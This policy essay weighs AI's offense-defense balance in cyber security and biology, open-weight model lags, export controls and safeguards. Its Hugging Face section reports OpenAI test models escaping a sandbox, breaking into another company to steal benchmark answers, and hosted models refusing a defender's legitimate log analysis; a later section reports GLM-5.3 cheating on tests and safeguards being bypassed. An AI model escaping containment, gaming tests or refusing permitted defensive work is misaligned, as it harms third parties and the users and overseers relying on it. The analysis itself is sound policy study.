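In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe study how a conflict changes when both sides invest more in it. They use contest success functions, which are formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of winning. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks, increasing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

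A small calculation shows how this could work for software. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders have the same AI, so each side finds any given flaw with the same probability *p*. If the two searches are independent and defenders repair everything they find, the number of flaws that attackers can use is

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have an independent chance *p* of finding any one of them. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss. On average, that is 9 flaws when *p* is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and 9 again when it is 90%. As an article in War on the Rocks explains, better tools at first mainly help attackers find flaws that defenders have missed, but in the long run defenders find every flaw, leaving nothing to exploit.

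This happy ending depends on repairs. If defenders repair only a fraction *r* of what they find, attackers can use 100 × *p* × (1 − *rp*) flaws:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if defenders repair 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 58 |
| 100% | 0 | 60 |

The number of usable flaws peaks when *p* equals 1/(2*r*). If *r* is below one half, the peak lies above 100%, so better AI for both sides always increases the number of usable flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that the theory assumes companies will invest in defence. The largest technology companies do, and anyone who owns an Apple device or uses Google's servers gets some of the benefit. But those customers often also run their own software, which nobody else will repair for them.

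The formula also assumes that the two sides search independently, but they may not if they use the same model. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who handles security reports for open-source software, wrote that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as one that others could trivially find. The oss-sec mailing list's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) quotes him and suggests that other maintainers facing similar floods of reports agree. If both sides find the same flaws, the faster side wins. Developers can search new software before they publish it, but they have no such head start with the old software that hospitals, banks and power stations already run.

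Responding faster can also reduce the damage after a break-in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and on responding to attacks, and an attacker who then decides how hard to try. When attacks were very cheap, the defender did best by putting all the extra money into response. This defender's expected time under attack was 0.30 and total cost 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 for a defender who could improve only discovery, in the model's own units. When attacks cost twice as much, both defenders faced the same 58% chance of a break-in, but the one who could also respond faster needed less than half the discovery rate.

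History gives limited guidance. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes, and a graph of death rates in conflict shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that death rates do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. For example, nuclear weapons made attacks far more destructive, but the states that had them then largely avoided fighting one another.

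### Marginal risk

An attacker without the newest AI still has search engines, textbooks, older models and hired help. The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it adds beyond what these tools already allow. If an attack has a 10% chance of success with existing tools and a 12% chance with the new model, the release adds 2 percentage points to the risk. Benefits are measured the same way, since defenders also have older tools.

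Supporters of wide access often argue that a particular release adds little marginal risk. This can be true of every release and still mislead, because small increases compound. If each new model raised attackers' chance of success by 10% relative to the previous model, their chance after ten releases would be about 2.6 times as high, even though no model looked dangerous compared with its predecessor.

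The result also depends on whether closed models count as existing tools. They should, at least in part, because a criminal who can get help from a closed model gains less from an open one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use its Claude models for hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse, in operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But Anthropic could stop these people because their requests passed through its own service, and it can report only the misuse it noticed.

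### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face found that some of the best commercial models would not help it respond when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026. Supporters of wide access quickly began citing the case.

The attack began inside OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) says it was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full capability, the company had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the filters that protect its public products. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models, might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers from a live database. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were "hyperfocused"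 on solving the test.

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. When they sent destructive commands to cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

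Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the break-in from the defenders' side. The company uses a language model to pick out real threats from its daily security alerts, and this system flagged the break-in. Staff then had to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent material from the log to leading models hosted by other companies. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

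The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The model helped them reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered the public models on its site.

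At that point Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it. Before OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, David Sacks wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that they had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face was more cautious in its technical account, writing that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising other companies to have a model ready on their own computers before an attack.

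Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the tools that had failed it. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* calls the case a clear example of why open models make cyber defence easier.

The case shows that safeguards can obstruct a defender in an emergency, and that an open-weight model can fill the gap. It is much weaker evidence about the overall balance between attackers and defenders. The attackers were closed models whose developer had deliberately weakened their safeguards, so the case doesn't show how much open weights help criminals. GLM-5.2 was also four to seven months behind the frontier, according to an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It was still good enough to read the logs, which suggests that defenders need some capable open model,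 though perhaps not the most dangerous one available.

OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted security teams wider use of its models, but it added Hugging Face only after the break-in. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme before July, a hosted model might have read the logs without refusing. But its staff would have had to send stolen credentials and details of an attack in progress to an outside company, possibly OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack. Access to a hosted model can also be withdrawn. Less than a month before the attack, the US order on foreign users had led Anthropic to disable Fable for every customer.

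On the other hand, Hugging Face had the hardware to run a large model and engineers who knew how to do it. A small clinic has neither, so it would probably get more protection from a security firm with vetted access than from weights it could not use. The defensive case for open weights is strongest for organisations in between, which have technical staff but no place in a vetted programme.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

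Z.ai has tried to show that open-weight developers can help defenders on a larger scale. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it opened a public list of flaws found by its models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai claims more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them in the two most serious categories. Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects.

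Z.ai had a commercial reason to present its model as a defensive tool when it announced the model. The list is also weaker evidence for open weights than it looks, because Z.ai published it before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Any flaws the model had found by then came from controlled use, which a closed developer could have managed equally well. Evidence for wide release would have to show what outsiders found once they had the weights.

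Closed models have run into a different difficulty, which is that they find flaws faster than maintainers fix them. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, including some that nobody had independently checked, and the maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12%.

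That percentage will rise, because many reports were recent and repairs take time, but it is still far below the one-half threshold in the simple formula. A fix also protects only those who install it. AI has made finding flaws much easier, while checking and repairing them still depend heavily on people, some of them volunteers. Giving more people a tool that finds flaws would add to the queue of flaws awaiting repair, unless the tool also wrote repairs that maintainers could trust.

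### Attacks with open models

Anthropic argues that GLM-5.3 gives attackers a skilled model with weak safeguards. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could independently build complete attacks on software. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but could also help defenders.

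The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but organisations that don't sell one have reported some of the same findings. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment in which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. CAISI (2026) had earlier found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks. Since attackers could already get an unguarded model, GLM-5.3's weak safeguards add less risk than they otherwise would, and the main added risk comes from its greater skill. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that this skill is close to Claude Mythos Preview's, with GLM-5.3 building working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos.

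Test results can mislead, however. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when the security firm Irregular examined GLM-5.3, the model completed some multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests it broke its instructions and cheated to get the right answers. A model that cheats may be less skilled than its score implies. It is also risky for defenders to use, because they need to know whether a reported repair is real.

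Evidence from real attacks is thinner. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the argument for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence for his view, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had a log of the entire attack and still could not identify the model behind it.

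Reported attacks are hard to interpret for the same reason. In August, researchers at the security company Dream said that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model as easily as an open one. The report therefore shows that attackers use freely available AI software, but not whether they needed open weights.

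For ordinary crime, open weights may matter mainly because they are cheap and private. Criminals already buy specially made chatbots, stolen account keys and prompts that defeat safeguards. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), an analyst at the security firm Halcyon said that criminals could now download GLM-5.2 and produce their own phishing emails and fraud scripts. Another researcher in the same article said that much AI-made malware isn't very good yet, and that few criminals have the skill to use AI on the scale they would like. The second comment is more persuasive because security firms earn more when customers are worried.

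In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe accepts that the danger is serious. With open weights, attackers can look for unknown flaws where no company is watching, and run long scams in fluent local language with little human effort. Yet Saxe does not conclude that restriction is the answer, and wants a discussion less focused on keeping the most capable models from attackers. That is a reasonable response to a model that people have already downloaded, but it does not settle whether the next developer should publish a more capable one.

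### Why biology may be different

In Anthropic's statement on open weights, Amodei worries that a capable model could let people quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence would take several years even in the best case. He compares the defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated the Covid-19 vaccines.

An AI that designed a Covid-19 vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days, because scientists designed one of the vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators did not authorise any vaccine until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of those eleven months, and vaccinating the rest of the world took much longer.

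Infections grow in the meantime. If cases doubled every six days and nothing slowed them, one case would become 100 million in about 160 days, less than half the time the first vaccine took. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but a response that works for software may still fail here, because a health service cannot get a vaccine to a million people overnight the way a company can send a repair to a million computers.

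Masks and air filters work even against a virus that nobody has identified. But factories have to make them, and someone has to store or install them before an attack. A country that had done this would be much safer, whatever AI its enemies had. Better AI would do little to speed up the factories of a country that had not prepared.

Giving defenders the better model may not help enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observes that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. If models in some field approach a limit, the best model will be hardly better than the rest, and defenders will lose the advantage of having it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase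 it.

Vaccine makers, public health laboratories and university departments do most of the technical work against disease, whereas everyone with a computer has something to protect. A programme that vets its users could therefore reach many of the people who defend against pathogens. It would still miss some good scientists, particularly in poorer countries, but leaving them out would have to do great harm to justify giving everyone a model that could design a pathogen. General help with biology, such as explaining a textbook or analysing a patient's test results, does not raise this problem.

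All this assumes that AI can give novices abilities they lack, and the evidence on that is mixed. Amodei said Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed a possible doubling or tripling of the likelihood of success. A randomised trial that summer by the research group Active Site found no clear benefit. Active Site gave AI models to some of the 153 inexperienced participants and left the others with ordinary internet resources, then set them all laboratory tasks that modelled parts of the work of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet group. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

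Those percentages correspond to only four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling in the rate. The models it tested are also more than a year old. Researchers cannot ethically ask anyone to make a real weapon, so the most dangerous steps remain untested, and a trial lasting one summer cannot reproduce the sustained help over many months that worries Amodei. The trial also did not measure how much time the same AI saves a vaccine maker, which is needed to compare the benefits to attackers and defenders.

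### What would change each side's mind

In cyber security, defenders will probably gain more in the long run, because programmers can repair software and copy the repair at almost no cost. Attackers may gain more for some years before then, while AI finds flaws faster than people fix them. The balance varies between tasks. Wide access to models that can read logs looks clearly worthwhile, since a model some months behind the frontier did this work at Hugging Face. It is harder to justify for a model that can turn a newly found flaw into a working attack while most reported flaws remain unfixed.

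Supporters of wide access should reconsider if investigators trace a series of damaging attacks to open-weight models and show that the attackers had no comparable alternative. They should also reconsider if vetted access programmes start admitting small organisations quickly and without wrongly refusing them, because fewer defenders would then need open weights. Supporters of restriction should reconsider if maintainers start fixing most reported flaws within days, users install the fixes, and losses from cyberattacks stay level or fall as open-weight models improve.

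In biology the case for restricting the most dangerous abilities is stronger, because an attack could spread faster than people could make and distribute a defence. A larger trial would be informative if it gave novices current models without safeguards and months of practice on harmless substitutes for dangerous pathogens. If novices with AI did no better than novices with only the internet, the added risk of publishing such a model would look small and the case for restriction would be much weaker. If they succeeded several times as often, supporters of wide access would need to explain which defenders could offset that advantage. Stockpiles of protective equipment and clean air in most public buildings could also weaken the case for restriction, even without new findings about AI, because a capable attacker would then do much less harm.

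## Whether restrictions can hold, and for how long

Defences such as stockpiles and air filters take time to put in place, so it matters how long restrictions can keep a dangerous ability from spreading. If an open-weight model would match a restricted one within months, restriction gains only a short delay, while denying people a useful tool and perhaps requiring intrusive enforcement. Supporters of restriction need to show either that governments can make the delay long or that defenders can do something useful with a short one.

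In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that how long restrictions can hold depends on whether a government is trying to contain the frontier of AI or a fixed level of ability. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, so few can follow. A fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, may need a world-class computing cluster at first, but the cost of reproducing it then falls quickly. She says the same ability can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

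Terrorists need only a fixed level of AI capability, so restrictions become harder to enforce if reaching that level takes fewer resources each year. To illustrate this, Toner imagines a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling what developers build and how it spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

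### How far behind open-weight models are

The best measurements of the capability lag come from tests of hacking skill. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, the institute looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

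One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding flaws in software, breaking into websites and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight were suitable for security experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a four-month lag that held at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

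The other part used simulated networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier for hacking. Overall, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it had tested internally in 2025.

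The open-weight models were also cheaper at advertised prices. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro on such a network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help if success were partly luck, but not if the model always got stuck at the same step.

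AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results, since it has only a few networks. Those networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. When a model stalls, the results do not show whether it lacks hacking skill or cannot sustain a long plan. The study covers only hacking, so it gives no estimate for biology. AISI also matched the open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps it had seen.

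American government testers at CAISI reached similar figures. Their *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. But the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview varied greatly between tests. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, so the test was too easy to separate them. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

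Developers' own comparisons can make the lag look shorter than it is. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. But when CAISI gave it an unpublished programming test, which could not have been in its training data, it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6.

When the British and American governments jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it trailed the leading models most on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. The most serious result in that test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 achieved this with none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it with 20 on average. In another test, "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step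 28.5 for the leading American models.

Averages can make a model look safer than it is, however, because attackers can try again. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten. If its true success rate were 10% and the runs were independent, an attacker making ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They called the results preliminary, and had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability.

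### Results since August

Part of that gap closed within weeks. In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, reporting an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, more than twice GLM-5.2's. This is close to CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately and their results may not be strictly comparable. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of the skill that ExploitBench measures, and Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with similar abilities "have now arrived".

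GLM-5.3 still trailed the newest closed models in Z.ai's figures, which put Mythos 5 at 78.0%. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models.

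The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. Neither model completed the hardest network.

| Open-weight model | Who measured, and what | Closed model or period it matched | Lag |
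|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, hacking index | Frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while the hacking ability of openly available models has risen. Withers's 2024 *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the gap. In hacking, at least, it has so far shortened and then stayed about the same.

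All these figures measure the lag from the day a closed model was released. Its developer may have had it for months by then, so the lag behind the best model in existence is longer. They also measure the lag only on the day an open-weight model is released. If Moonshot publishes a model that is five months behind and nobody releases a better open-weight model for six months, the lag grows to 11 months before it shrinks again.

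### What shortens the lag

Distillation lets followers catch up cheaply. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of distillation and the Treasury threatened sanctions. But if a closed model's safeguards stop it from writing working attacks, followers have few examples to copy. This could partly explain the poor results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the hardest tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as a possible reason.

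Developers can also improve a model cheaply by giving it more practice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai started from GLM-5.2 instead of training a new model from scratch. It had the model attempt a larger and more varied set of tasks in simulated workplaces, many of them built by AI agents, and rewarded it for success. Z.ai wanted the model to get better at finding security flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2. Other developers can start from the same published weights, and Z.ai has described much of its method.

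Cheaper training helps everyone who comes later. If the cost of reaching a given ability fell tenfold each year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $1 million to match three years later. A follower also knows the ability is achievable, so it avoids some of the leader's failed experiments.

Sanctions may do little to weaken Chinese developers' motive to catch up. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that sanctions restrict what these developers can obtain but do not change the incentives behind distillation. While Washington was discussing penalties, Chinese cities were competing to reward AI companies, and Beijing was handing out vouchers for computing power.

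### What lengthens the lag

American controls on advanced chips make it harder for Chinese companies to train large models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls have so far helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, although Chinese rivals are finding ways round them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of compute leaves their country about two years behind. Measured lags of four to seven months suggest that distillation and better training methods make up for much of this shortage, at least in hacking.

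Chinese companies could get round the controls by renting chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on this practice, which it calls remote access, on 16 November 2026, according to *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule* by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

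Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all such access, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November). A Moonshot model that was five months behind on release could then be 17 months behind, instead of 11, by the time its replacement arrived. Other Chinese developers might fill the gap, but the rule applies to them as well. The rule is too recent to have affected the models measured so far.

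Chip controls restrict the training of large models more than their use. Blanco notes that Z.ai published instructions for running GLM-5.3 on Chinese Ascend processors on the day it released the model's weights.

Secrecy also lengthens the lag, since outsiders cannot distil a model that only its developer's staff can use. But Anthropic did not gain a long lead in hacking by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. GLM-5.3 was available for anyone to download 140 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

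### How open release is changing

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on its safeguards. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, report that selected partners got access first and that Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told them that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

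Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early. An 11-day delay gives partners time to test a model and repair a few urgent flaws, but it adds little to a lag of several months. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could no longer reserve any function for verified users.

GLM-5.3 also has a new licence. GLM-5.2 used the standard MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model. Blanco reports that the new text is nearly the same but adds a condition for companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months. They must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition gives Z.ai some power over the largest cloud companies, but it does not restrict start-ups, and criminals would ignore it. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the plain MIT licence, and people had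 downloaded it more than 440,000 times by 2 September, nearly five times as often as the full model.

The Chinese government could have a much larger effect than any licence. In July its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China (2026). Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which companies freely release basic models, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones in China. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would close its models, and the open releases have continued.

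On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would also ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

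CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month, treats the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open weights. The draft has large exceptions, though. It doesn't cover technology that is already public or access through websites and apps, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. A future GLM model that was good at finding flaws might need a licence, or might qualify for the simpler procedure. Much depends on the final rules, and consultation on the draft ended only on 15 November.

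If China closed its best models, the lag would probably lengthen at once, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. But the Chinese government would then control access to them.

### Whether a ban could work

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. In the United States, a ban on publishing weights would first have to survive the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

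Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which would make a ban on open release easier to defend. But they also describe such restrictions as a prior restraint, meaning that officials block something before it is published. American courts are very reluctant to allow this. The government's attempt to stop *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb was also a prior restraint.

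Existing US export law would be hard to use against open-weight models. The regulations do not cover software that its makers have already distributed widely, an exception that an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog links to free access to information. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that a January 2025 US rule on exporting model weights applied only to certain closed models. So the US government could use export law against Anthropic's closed models in June, but would have found it much harder to use against a model that anyone could download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

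Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban on open-weight models would be enforceable because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Governments also ban guns and copyright infringement, even though some people break those laws.

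A ban is more likely to work on the largest models because they need so much memory. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, and a common form of compression halves that. A gaming card holds a few dozen gigabytes, so most people would need to rent hardware or buy an expensive server to run the model. A ban could keep a model of this size from many casual criminals. It would be less effective against a foreign government or a group that had saved a copy and owned a server, and it would weaken as smaller models reached the same ability.

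In July, US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, but the ban would not have stopped criminals abroad from using them. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, called a categorical ban imprudent. It argued that American start-ups and scientists rely on open models, and that governments should regulate conduct instead of code. A CNAS commentary from August 2026 recommends gathering better evidence about Chinese models and taking direct action against China's AI developers, rather than banning the models or ignoring their risks.

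### Safeguards that last

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with a little further training. If developers could make safeguards that survived this, publishing weights would be less dangerous and governments would have less reason to consider a ban.

Most safeguards teach a model to refuse requests that it could otherwise fulfil. Another method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted relearning the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the question.

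The method is promising for biology, where some of the most dangerous knowledge is specialised. It would probably work less well for hacking, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. The models in the experiment were also less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and a determined group could train for longer.

AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends deciding case by case how openly to release each model's weights, and investing in technical safeguards and society's preparedness.

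### The adaptation buffer

Toner agrees with supporters of restriction that terrorists might use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, but she thinks strict, permanent restrictions would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She proposes treating the lag before dangerous abilities spread as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She says developers can lengthen this period by delaying open release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

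For software, the buffer between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 lasted 140 days. Suppose that confirming a flaw takes 14 days, writing a repair takes 30 and getting users to install it takes 60. The whole process then takes 104 days, so the buffer would be long enough to deal with any flaw that defenders found in the first 36 days.

In practice, repairs were limited by how fast maintainers could make them. By early November they had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, an average of at most about 90 a month since Glasswing began in April. At that pace, fixing the rest would take four years. Another 140 days of restriction would have allowed roughly 400 more repairs. Paying for twice as many maintainers during the original 140 days would have achieved the same without further delaying access to a model.

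For cyber security, Toner also suggests warning the operators of power grids and water systems about coming attacks, putting new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

A buffer of 140 days is much too short to develop, test and approve a vaccine, and a laboratory can't start before it knows which virus to target. Toner therefore suggests preparations that would work against many diseases, such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, a universal flu vaccine, factories that can switch products quickly, stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and checks on DNA orders. She says she is no expert in either field and offers her lists only as a sketch.

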